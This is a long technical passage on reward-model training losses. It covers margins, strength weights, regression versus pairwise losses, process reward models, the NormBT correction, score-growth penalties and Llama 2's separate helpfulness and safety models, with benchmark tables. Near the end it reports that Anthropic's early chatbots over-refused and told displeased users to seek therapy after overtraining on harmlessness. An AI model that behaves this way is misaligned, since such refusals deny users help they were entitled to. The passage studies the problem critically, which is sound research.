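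HelpSteer2-Preference also expects the weight to reduce the effect of wrong labels, because people make more mistakes about slight preferences than about strong ones. Suppose the three strengths are equally common and, from slightest to strongest, 20%, 10% and 5% of their labels are wrong. Wrong labels then make up 11.7% of the data but only 9.2% of the total weight. However, a wrong "much better" label has three times the weight of a wrong "slightly better" label.

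### When labels conflict

The two losses are also lowest at different gaps when annotators disagree. If 82% of the labels favour one response, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.5, the log odds. Giving all of these labels a weight of 3 doesn't change this gap, since it multiplies the loss on every label equally. With a margin of 2 on every label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.3. This is no longer the log odds, and RLHF with $\beta = 1$ would make the better response about 26 times as likely as the other instead of 4.6 times.

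A weight also distorts the scores when one side prefers its choice more strongly than the other. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The plain loss puts A ahead by 0.41, and adding margins of 1 and 3 barely changes this, to 0.40. But weights of 1 and 3 give A's supporters a total weight of 0.6 and B's supporters 1.2, so the model puts B ahead by 0.69. A developer who adds a strength weight is therefore making a value judgement that a strong minority can outvote a mild majority. Wang and colleagues avoided most of these conflicts within a pair by reducing its labels to a single number, though labels on similar pairs can still conflict.

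Neither loss uses everything that "slightly better" means. Both keep pushing the scores of such a pair apart, even at a gap of 10, although the annotator has said that the difference is small. A model for ordered categories would handle this by giving each strength its own range. With boundaries at 0, 2 and 4, for example,

$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(\Delta - 2).$$

This probability peaks at 46% when the gap is 1. At a gap of 5 it is only 4%, so training pulls the scores back together. In these terms, a margin loss treats each label as "at least this much better", because $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ is the probability of landing anywhere above the boundary $m$.

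### Margins from Llama 2 to Llama 3

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta introduced the margin to reward modelling in *Llama 2*. Their annotators labelled each preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The team tried a small and a large set of margins on the helpfulness model, one of Llama 2's two reward models, and measured its pairwise accuracy on Meta's own test data.

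| Label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The margins raised accuracy by about half a point overall and by up to 1.6 points on the clearest pairs, where they helped most. The larger margins gained slightly more on clear pairs but lost a little on near-ties. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which fits the calculation above, where a margin of 2 more than doubled the fitted gap. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of scores.

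*UltraFeedback* took its margins from GPT-4's ratings, so it needed no separate question about the strength of a preference, but this ties the loss to the units of the rating scale. A margin of 3 corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. If the same judge rates the same responses on a scale twice as long, the margin becomes 6 and the odds become 400 to 1.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama 3's developers dropped the margin and went back to the plain loss in 2024 because the improvement shrank as they collected more data. A plausible reason is that a large dataset already shows how strong a preference is. If one kind of answer beats another 95 times out of 100, a reward model trained with the plain loss can learn a wide gap between their scores from the win rate alone. With only a few thousand pairs, the win rates are less informative, so the stated strength would add more.

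### What the strength was worth

HelpSteer2-Preference is a dataset of that smaller kind. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. They also trained a model by regression on the helpfulness ratings and used it as the starting point for a second round of pairwise training.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
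|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Strength weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then plain loss | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then strength weight | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

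Weighting the loss by preference strength beat the plain loss by 1.2 points from a fresh start and by 1.0 after regression. Adding a margin gave no overall gain from a fresh start and a gain of 0.3 points after regression. It is mildly encouraging that the weighted loss came out ahead both times, but the differences are small for a test with 2,985 pairs. At that size, a score near 92 has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone.

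The way Wang and colleagues selected the models adds to the doubt. For each loss they tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the best score. Selecting models on the same benchmark used to compare them inflates the reported scores, possibly some more than others. The developers of NormBT, a later correction for uneven updates across pairs, tested both variants again.

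Wang and colleagues also adapted the three losses to direct preference optimisation, and report that the weighted version performed best. It did on two of their three benchmarks, but on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the strength of the preferences made no visible difference. The plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of almost 3 points either way.

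Their best reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, after they extrapolated the change in weights from the regression model to the final one. Skywork's model, trained with the logistic loss, scored 93.8 overall but led in Chat Hard by 91.4 to 85.7. Wang and colleagues traced this gap to the test labels. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts of Chat Hard labelled by people, but Skywork's led by 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4, which had also judged some of the pairs in Skywork's training data. A difference between two reward models on RewardBench can therefore come from whose preferences they learned, so it is safest to compare losses when every model trains on labels from the same annotators, as in the table above.

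A binary label also discards the annotator's reasons, which the dataset includes in writing. Wang and colleagues trained a model to read both responses, write reasons of this kind and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 when they trained it to name the better response without giving reasons. On this amount of data, the written reasons did not help the model judge, although they would help a person check its judgement.

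### Fitting the ratings themselves

Regression uses a pointwise loss, which involves one response at a time instead of a pair. If an annotator gave a response the rating $s$, the loss is $(r - s)^2$. In the table, regression does about as well as the best pairwise loss applied to the same language model, 93.0 against 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels.

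The regression and pairwise models were not trained in exactly matching ways. The regression model made two passes over the HelpSteer2 ratings and took three times as much computation as the pairwise models, which made only one pass over the filtered pairs because they overfitted with a second.

Regression scores are easier to interpret than pairwise scores, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. They mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful response, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. The best pairwise model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

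Wang and colleagues also tried converting ratings into pairs. They took the regression model, which had an average score of 93.0 across the four categories, and trained it further with the weighted loss on pairs derived from the same ratings it had learned from. The average was 92.9 after this training, compared with 93.7 when the same procedure used preferences that annotators had given directly. Converted pairs could add little because the model had already learned the ratings, and because pairs with equal ratings drop out even though annotators often preferred one of the two responses.

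The order of training mattered too. When Wang and colleagues trained on preferences first and ratings second, the score was 92.2.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines preferences with much coarser ratings. Its reward model predicts a probability for each possible rating of a response, and optional labels of good, normal or bad specify which part of the scale it should use. The labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size, but slightly lowered the RewardBench score at all four sizes. This is therefore only weak evidence that preferences and ratings complement each other.

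### When differences help

Some of the disagreement about ratings and pairs goes away once one writes the pointwise loss in terms of the gap. Let $e_1 = r_1 - s_1$ and $e_2 = r_2 - s_2$ be the errors on two responses to the same prompt. Then

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2)^2.$$

The term with $e_1 - e_2$ measures how far the score gap is from the difference between the ratings. The term with $e_1 + e_2$ measures whether the two scores are at the right level. Best-of-n sampling and RLHF depend only on the gaps, so one can fit just the differences. Whether to do so depends on whether the level contains useful information or mostly noise.

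Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this choice for people who have numerical ratings and could use them either way. They assume that the true rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$ has two parts,

$$r^*(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x),$$

where $f$ is something the reward model can learn and $b$ is an arbitrary shift that affects every response to the prompt equally. A question may be so hard that all the answers get low ratings, for example. Subtracting one rating from another removes $b$ completely.

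Left in, the shift can teach a model the wrong lesson. Suppose a very simple reward model sees only whether an answer is short or long, and that long answers are always one point better:

| Prompt | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Three, each rated 4 | One, rated 5 |
| Hard | One, rated 1 | Three, each rated 2 |

The short answers have an average rating of 3.25 and the long ones 2.75, because most of the short answers came from the easy prompt. Regression on the ratings therefore gives short answers the higher score. Regression on the differences within each prompt finds the correct advantage of one point for long answers. A larger model that could recognise hard prompts would avoid the mistake without taking differences, because the mistake shrinks as the model gets better at predicting $b$.

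Lee and colleagues prove this in general for a finite set of candidate reward models. Their error bound for pointwise regression includes a term for the part of the ratings that no candidate can fit, which more data does not remove. Their bound for regression on differences has no such term. They also construct a case in which pointwise regression keeps choosing inferior responses no matter how many prompts it is trained on, while regression on differences chooses the best ones with a probability that quickly approaches 1.

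Using differences can waste data. Subtracting one noisy rating from another doubles the variance of the noise, and a prompt whose responses are all alike contributes nothing. If 2% of the responses to each prompt differ from the rest in the quality that matters, only 4% of prompts with two responses have both kinds, rising to 15% with eight responses. Pointwise regression can still learn from the other prompts by comparing ratings across them.

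For reward models that are weighted sums of known features, neither method is therefore always better. Each method's error bound contains a factor that measures how far unusual responses, or unusual differences between responses, are from typical ones. Lee and colleagues give examples in which either factor is arbitrarily larger than the other. The bounds are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that the method with the larger factor does worse.

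The experiments show a crossover. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt, pointwise regression chose better responses in every run without a shift between prompts, except in the setting where no prompt had responses of both kinds. When 2% of responses were of the rarer kind, it lost this advantage as the shift grew.

Lee and colleagues then sampled responses to 1,000 real prompts from a small Llama model and had three existing reward models rate them. Using fixed representations of the text, they fitted one linear scorer to the ratings and another to the differences between ratings. For all three reward models, the scorer fitted to differences selected significantly better responses than the scorer fitted to ratings when there were 64 or more rated responses per prompt. With 512, the gap between its selected response and the best one was 10%, 13% and 24% smaller.

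Few human datasets have close to 64 responses per prompt (HelpSteer2 has two, and InstructGPT had at most nine), so the result matters mainly to developers who use a program or another model as the rater. Some of the advantage of using differences may come from the choice of raters, because a reward model trained on pairs has an arbitrary level for each prompt. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest reduction came with ArmoRM, which learned from ratings by regression.

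All of the theorems concern squared differences between numerical ratings. They do not cover the logistic loss, which uses only which rating is higher, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds there. The shift $b$ also cancels in the logistic loss, but the effect on the variance is less clear because turning a difference into a label discards its size. Earlier results on whether pairs work better than ratings are mixed, including those of the 2017 ablation with video clips.

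### Pairs of reasoning steps

Reward models for mathematical reasoning often score each step of a solution, so that a search can abandon a bad line of reasoning early. Developers usually train them with a pointwise loss, cross-entropy on steps that people have marked as correct or incorrect. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that such models accept too many wrong steps. One model with 7 billion parameters accepted 95% of the correct steps in PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgements, but also 69.3% of the incorrect ones.

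They blame the balance of the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used public dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct, even though only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A model that has learned nothing else minimises cross-entropy by giving every step a 73% chance of being correct, and so accepts them all. This base rate has no effect on a pairwise loss, because every correct step is paired with an incorrect one.

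Agrawal and colleagues' system, PRISM, uses the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same beginning of a solution. The shared beginning serves as the prompt. They got about 26,000 pairs from the existing labels, then brought the total to about 220,000 by using steps from later in a solution as wrong next steps. Training also moved gradually from easy pairs to hard ones. The false-positive rate on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%.

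To show why this matters, Agrawal and colleagues consider best-of-n sampling with a reward model that only accepts or rejects. If a share $p$ of the samples is correct, the model accepts all of them and it also accepts a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then even with unlimited samples the selected response is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

If half of the samples are correct, a false-positive rate of 69.3% limits the result to 59%, and a rate of 47.1% limits it to 68%. These figures are only an illustration, because they apply the rates for single steps to whole responses. Rejecting some correct responses does no such lasting harm, because more sampling will produce others.

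The 22-point drop can't be attributed to the pairwise loss alone, because PRISM also changed the training data and its order. Some of the new pairs are also questionable, because a step that comes early may be a legitimate shortcut. The false-positive rate depends on the score above which a step counts as correct, and the pairwise loss alone doesn't determine that threshold. Raising the threshold would lower the original model's rate too, but more correct steps would be rejected.

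Agrawal and colleagues isolate the effect of the pairwise loss in a simulation by training identical networks on the same matched pairs. The network trained with the pairwise loss ordered close cases more accurately than the one trained with cross-entropy on single steps. This is better evidence for the loss than the headline figure, although it comes from a simulation rather than the full system.

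## Uneven updates across pairs and the NormBT correction

Margins, strength weights and soft labels all change the loss gradient with respect to a pair's two scores. But two pairs with the same gradient on their scores can change the network's parameters by very different amounts. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to how far apart the network's internal representations of the two responses are, and proposes a correction, NormBT, that makes the updates more even.

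### From the push to the weights

The head receives the network's final representation of a prompt and response, a list of a few thousand numbers $h(x,y)$. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$r(x,y) = v \cdot h(x,y) + b.$$

Write $h_c$ and $h_r$ for the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The constant cancels in the score gap, which is $\Delta = v \cdot (h_c - h_r)$. The derivative of the gap with respect to $v$ is therefore $h_c - h_r$. Multiplying it by the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap gives

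$$\nabla_v L = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,(h_c - h_r), \qquad \|\nabla_v L\| = \sigma(-\Delta)\,\|h_c - h_r\|.$$

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares, so the size of the head's gradient is the push multiplied by the distance between the two representations. The usual account includes only the push. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, for example, describes it as a form of "implicit hard-example mining". But some of the hardest pairs are nearly identical, and the small distance between their representations can shrink the gradient.

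The prompt for one such pair in RewardBench asks for a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number $n$ that is not itself prime. The chosen program checks whether each divisor of $n$ is prime, while the rejected one checks whether $n$ is prime, which it never is, so the program always returns 1. The programs differ by only one letter, and the network represents them almost identically. Raising the chosen program's score moves $v$ towards $h_c$, and lowering the rejected program's score moves it away from $h_r$. Because $h_c$ and $h_r$ are so similar, these movements nearly cancel, and the update is small even if the model scores the rejected program higher. If one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, the representations differ more and less of the update cancels.

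Suppose a model misorders one pair of each kind by a score gap of 0.5, and the pairs' distances are 1 and 10. The last row of the table shows the gap after one step of gradient descent on the head alone, with a learning rate of 0.01.

| | Near-identical programs | Refusal and compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 10 |
| Push on each score | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Size of the head's gradient | 0.62 | 6.2 |
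| Score gap before the step | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Score gap after the step | −0.494 | +0.12 |

The distance affects the last row in two ways. It makes the step ten times as large, and it makes the gap ten times as sensitive to a step of a given size. A single step puts the distant pair in the right order but hardly affects the close pair.

The comparison assumes that both pairs have the same error, but the errors don't stay equal during training. Once the distant pair has a reward gap of 5, its error is 0.007 and its gradient is 0.07, well below the close pair's 0.62. The imbalance should therefore matter most early in training. It should also matter later for distant pairs whose labels conflict, since their errors never get close to zero.

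### The rest of the network

The formula is exact for the head, but the head contains only a tiny share of the network's weights. For the rest, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound. They assume that when two responses have similar representations, a change in the weights also affects those representations similarly, with a difference of at most $G$ times the distance. If $\phi$ stands for all the weights below the head, then

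$$\|\nabla_\phi L\| \le \sigma(-\Delta)\,\|v\|\,G\,\|h_c - h_r\|.$$

Under this assumption, a close pair must have a small gradient, but a distant pair doesn't have to have a large one. The assumption is strong, since two different texts could have the same representation and still respond differently to a change in the weights.

The measurements are more persuasive than the bound. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same score gap, and therefore nearly the same push, and computed the gradient for the whole network. Within each group, the gradient grew steadily with the distance. Once they divided the push out of the full gradient, its size had a correlation of 0.93 with the distance for gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later.

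Reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and gradient of the four RewardBench categories. Distances were much larger for Chat and Safety pairs.

Any loss that depends only on the score gap has the same factor $h_c - h_r$ in its gradient as the logistic loss, so margins, focal factors and label smoothing do not remove the imbalance.

### Dividing by the distance

The most direct remedy would be to divide each pair's loss by the size of the gradient of its score gap, so that only the push determined the size of the update. That would require an extra backward pass for every pair. NormBT instead divides by the distance between the two responses' final representations, which the network has already computed to score them.

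The distances also drift as training changes the network, so a plain division would make the updates larger or smaller over time. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues multiply by a running average $\mu$ of the distances. After each batch, the new $\mu$ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. The loss on a pair is

$$L_{\text{NormBT}} = -\frac{\mu}{\|h_c - h_r\| + \epsilon}\,\log \sigma(\Delta),$$

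where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training treats the fraction as a constant. Otherwise the network could lower its loss simply by moving the two representations apart, which would shrink the fraction.

The two pairs above have distances of 1 and 10. With a running average of 5.5, they get weights of 5.5 and 0.55. Their head gradients are then both 3.4, compared with 0.62 and 6.2 under the plain loss. The correction evens out the gradients without changing their average size.

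The score gaps still change by different amounts. After one step, the close pair's gap rises by 0.034 and the distant pair's by 0.34, because a given change in $v$ changes the distant pair's gap ten times as much. Making the changes equal would require dividing by the square of the distance, but NormBT divides by the distance itself, so it removes only one of the two factors of ten.

The fraction acts as a strength weight derived from the network's representations rather than from an annotator. The distance between two responses is the same whichever one an annotator prefers, so a minority with strong preferences cannot outweigh a majority with mild ones.

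### Results on RewardBench

Xie and colleagues trained both models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. One was a random sample from Unified-Feedback, which combines several public preference datasets, and the other was the cleaned version of the Skywork data. They tuned the learning rate separately for the plain loss and its variants. They took the margins and strength weights from the differences between ratings in Unified-Feedback.

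| Trained on Unified-Feedback | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, plain loss | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| with margin | 95.81 | 37.50 | 78.65 | 72.98 | 71.23 |
| with strength weight | 96.09 | 38.38 | 77.57 | 78.09 | 72.53 |
| with label smoothing | 93.85 | 37.72 | 75.95 | 72.28 | 69.95 |
| with NormBT | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 | 73.57 |
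| Llama-3.2-3B, plain loss | 95.53 | 49.89 | 81.69 | 71.70 | 74.70 |
| with margin | 97.77 | 47.59 | 81.28 | 69.97 | 74.15 |
| with strength weight | 96.65 | 45.83 | 84.05 | 72.81 | 74.84 |
| with label smoothing | 95.53 | 49.78 | 79.73 | 72.52 | 74.39 |
| with NormBT | 96.93 | 49.78 | 84.19 | 76.93 | 76.96 |

| Trained on Skywork data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
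| gemma-2b-it, plain loss | 81.28 | 73.36 | 82.43 | 77.46 | 78.63 |
| with NormBT | 83.80 | 73.46 | 82.50 | 80.71 | 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, plain loss | 86.03 | 78.29 | 89.86 | 67.05 | 80.31 |
| with NormBT | 83.80 | 78.73 | 88.78 | 74.60 | 81.48 |

The paper reports an average of 75.24 for Llama with the plain loss on Unified-Feedback, but its four category scores average 74.70. With this corrected, NormBT gained 1.2 to 2.3 points in the four comparisons.

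Much of the improvement came from Reasoning, where the gains ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 points. For gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback, Reasoning accounts for the entire improvement because the changes in the other categories cancel out. Llama trained on the Skywork data lost 2.2 points in Chat and 1.1 in Safety. This pattern fits the theory, which predicts gains where the representations are close and possibly small losses where they are far apart. Chat Hard scores barely changed in any comparison, so NormBT doesn't seem to help with difficult pairs in general.

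A more direct check supports this. Xie and colleagues took the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models, plain or NormBT, ordered correctly, and sorted them by distance. NormBT's advantage was largest among the closest pairs.

Five models were trained with each loss on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, using different random seeds, to check how much of the gain was due to chance. With NormBT, the average score rose from 68.15 to 69.62, a gain of 1.46 with a reported uncertainty of 0.61. The Reasoning score rose by 5.16, with an uncertainty of 2.13. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

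The strength weight came second to NormBT for both models on Unified-Feedback, but it beat the plain loss by at most 0.3 points, compared with more than a point in HelpSteer2-Preference. Margins and label smoothing lowered the average for both models. Other researchers found the opposite with the same base model, gemma-2b-it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the plain loss gave RewardBench averages of 61.1 and 67.3 on two training sets. A margin improved these by 1.0 and 2.1 points, and label smoothing improved the first by 4.7. Results for these variants evidently depend on the data and the training set-up, and NormBT's gain is small compared with the differences between the two projects' results.

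### Taking the correction apart

Using gemma-2b-it and Unified-Feedback, Xie and colleagues also changed parts of NormBT and tried simpler remedies.

| Change | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Plain loss, limit on gradient size (5.0) | 77.96 | 72.69 |
| NormBT | 80.71 | 73.57 |
| NormBT without the running average | 65.04 | 67.78 |
| NormBT, distance averaged over all tokens | 70.97 | 69.68 |
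| NormBT, cosine similarity | 75.37 | 71.88 |
| NormBT with margin | 77.02 | 72.30 |
| NormBT with strength weight | 80.83 | 73.36 |
| NormBT with label smoothing | 80.96 | 73.46 |

Without the running average, the score was 4.5 points below that of the plain loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the drifting scale of the distances. A simpler explanation is that dividing by the distance lowered the effective learning rate. If a typical distance is 20, the division makes a typical update 20 times smaller. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't compensate for this. The more common Adam optimiser largely would, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The drop may therefore have little to do with the balance between pairs.

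Which representations are used to measure distance also matters. The head reads the last token's representation, so its gradient depends on the distance between the two responses' last-token representations. Averaging the representations over all tokens gave a worse result than making no correction.

Adding NormBT improved the results of the margin, the strength weight and label smoothing, but no combination reached the average score of NormBT alone. Limiting the size of the gradients recovered about a third of NormBT's gain, but a limit of 3.0 gave no gain. The paper prints the same four category scores for that limit as for another remedy, rescaling the representations before the head, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

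The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling on 1,000 prompts, with up to 402 responses to each. The responses the NormBT model selected scored higher than those selected by any other model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so it may share biases with the models being compared. The researchers did not train a language model with the scores.

It is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to larger models. The 27-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data scored 96.1 in Reasoning with the plain loss, so a gain of five points would be impossible. A better network may already represent correct and broken programs differently enough not to need the correction.

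### Close pairs and unreliable labels

Two responses can have similar representations because they differ in only one decisive detail or because they are about equally good. In the second case, the label may be nearly random, and the plain loss's small gradient helps by limiting the influence of this noise. NormBT enlarges the updates from both kinds of pair.

For example, suppose 30% of the labels are wrong among pairs at distance 1 and 5% among pairs at distance 10, and the two groups have equal numbers of pairs and equal pushes. Wrong labels then account for $(0.30 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10)/11$, or about 7%, of the total size of the head's gradients under the plain loss, and $(0.30 + 0.05)/2$, or 17.5%, under NormBT.

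Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it was small in their experiments, because they had removed pairs with equal ratings and the datasets were mostly curated or labelled by people. They advise care with noisier data. They didn't measure how often the labels of close pairs were wrong. NormBT is easiest to justify when someone can verify the labels, for instance by running the programs, because a label can then be trusted even if the two programs differ by only one letter. With ordinary chat data, a developer would benefit from having a sample of the closest pairs relabelled before using NormBT.

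### Scores that keep growing

NormBT balances updates across pairs but does not limit the overall size of the representations. If every distance doubles, the running average soon doubles too, the weights return to their old values, and the head's gradients end up twice as large.

The plain loss encourages such growth because it always falls as the gap widens. Training can widen the gap by lengthening $v$ in the direction of $h_c - h_r$, which happens faster when the representations are far apart. It can also move the representations apart in the direction of $v$, which happens faster when $v$ is long. Each change therefore speeds up the other. For example, if $v$ has length 1 and points along the difference between two representations at distance 2, the gap is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the length and the distance both grow by half, the gap becomes 4.5 and the loss falls to 0.01, although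 the order of the two responses does not change.

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that this growth makes reward models unreliable on unfamiliar text. They found that the lengths of the representations become more varied during training, which they consider the main reason reward models overfit. An unfamiliar response can then get an extreme score because its representation is unusually long.

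Their remedy is to add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, proportional to the square of the sum of all the scores in a batch:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2.$$

The penalty pulls the sum of the scores towards zero. In a batch with a single pair, scores of 6 and 0 incur a penalty of $36\lambda$, while scores of 3 and −3 incur none, though the gap is 6 in both cases. As written, the penalty therefore doesn't restrain large scores that cancel out. The gradient in the paper is for a slightly different penalty, on the square of each individual score, which would shrink the scores in both pairs.

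To test reward models on unfamiliar text, Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the annotator and trained on 51,200 pairs of UltraFeedback responses. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on familiar prompts and response styles was 81.3% with or without the penalty. When both the prompts and the language models that wrote the responses were new, the penalty raised accuracy from 75.3% to 76.0%. Normalising the scores to remove the influence of representation length altogether did worse than the plain loss in every test, so this length apparently carries some useful information.

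They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Skywork data and tested it on RM-Bench, which sorts its pairs by difficulty:

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs by up to 7.9 points and reduced it on easy ones by almost as much, so the overall score stayed the same. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a reward model works in RLHF, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it. The first row shows the model Skywork released, not one Hong and colleagues trained, but their model with the weakest penalty scored almost the same, which suggests that this made little difference.

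In RLHF with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, adding the penalty ($\lambda = 0.001$) to the reward model had a clearer effect on answer length than on win rate. Average length fell by 39%, from 2,180 with the plain reward model to 1,337 with the penalty. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 8.4% to 9.0%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points that the paper's abstract reports as a relative gain of 7%.

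The penalty and NormBT address different problems, so a developer could use both. Xie and colleagues leave open how NormBT would interact with such penalties.

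## Separate helpfulness and safety models in Llama 2

All the reward models described so far give a response a single score that combines whatever qualities the annotators had in mind. For Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each started as a copy of the chat model with a new head, and each had its own data mixture and variant of the Bradley–Terry loss.

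Llama 2 uses separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model would have to both judge which response is better and recognise adversarial prompts, which people write to draw out something harmful. The kind of prompt determines what "better" means. For example, a refusal is usually the better response to a request for help with a fraud, but the worse response to a request for a recipe.

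### Evidence from Anthropic's data

The worry about conflicting objectives came from earlier work at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the two sets of comparisons behind the HH-RLHF dataset. For one set, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke the chatbot and chose the more harmful response, which then served as the rejected one.

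Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A model trained on only helpfulness or only harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other kind, so it had learned a preference that was often wrong on the other test. For example, training only on harmlessness data could teach a model to favour refusals, which usually lose when someone wants help.

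The same experiments also give a reason to doubt that two models are necessary. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both objectives, and the proportions mattered less for larger models. Bai and colleagues also trained models on a weighted sum of the two losses. Raising the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model may in effect classify the prompt first and then choose a score to suit. Touvron and colleagues wanted to avoid making one model do both, but large models seem to manage it fairly well.

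The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness caused more trouble in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's early chatbots often told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A flat refusal is enough to score high on harmlessness, and because their crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, the data contained no examples chosen as very good replies to harmful requests. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Meta's annotators picked the safest response rather than the most harmful one.

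### Two mixtures of data

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the chatbot. For the safety data, they wrote prompts that they thought would elicit unsafe behaviour, chose the safer response according to a set of guidelines, and recorded which responses were safe. Only the chosen response was safe in 18% of the safety pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Touvron and colleagues excluded every pair with an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one because they believed people would also prefer the safer response.

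Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts sampled from Meta's safety data and from public datasets. The safety model used a mixture of 90% Meta safety comparisons and Anthropic harmlessness data, and 10% helpfulness comparisons from Meta and public sources.

The 10% of helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs with two safe responses. This is likely because annotators judge these pairs on qualities other than safety, such as which response answers the question better. Helpfulness comparisons contain many more examples of that kind of choice.

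### A classification term for safety

Annotators' safe and unsafe labels contain information that a pairwise loss cannot use. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, the Bradley–Terry loss only requires the less harmful one to score higher, and both scores could be anywhere on the scale. Touvron and colleagues therefore added a term that trains the safety model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Their appendix gives no formula, but the usual way to write such a loss would be

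$$L = -\log\sigma(s_c - s_r) - \lambda \sum_{i \in \{c,\,r\}} \big[t_i \log\sigma(s_i) + (1-t_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big],$$

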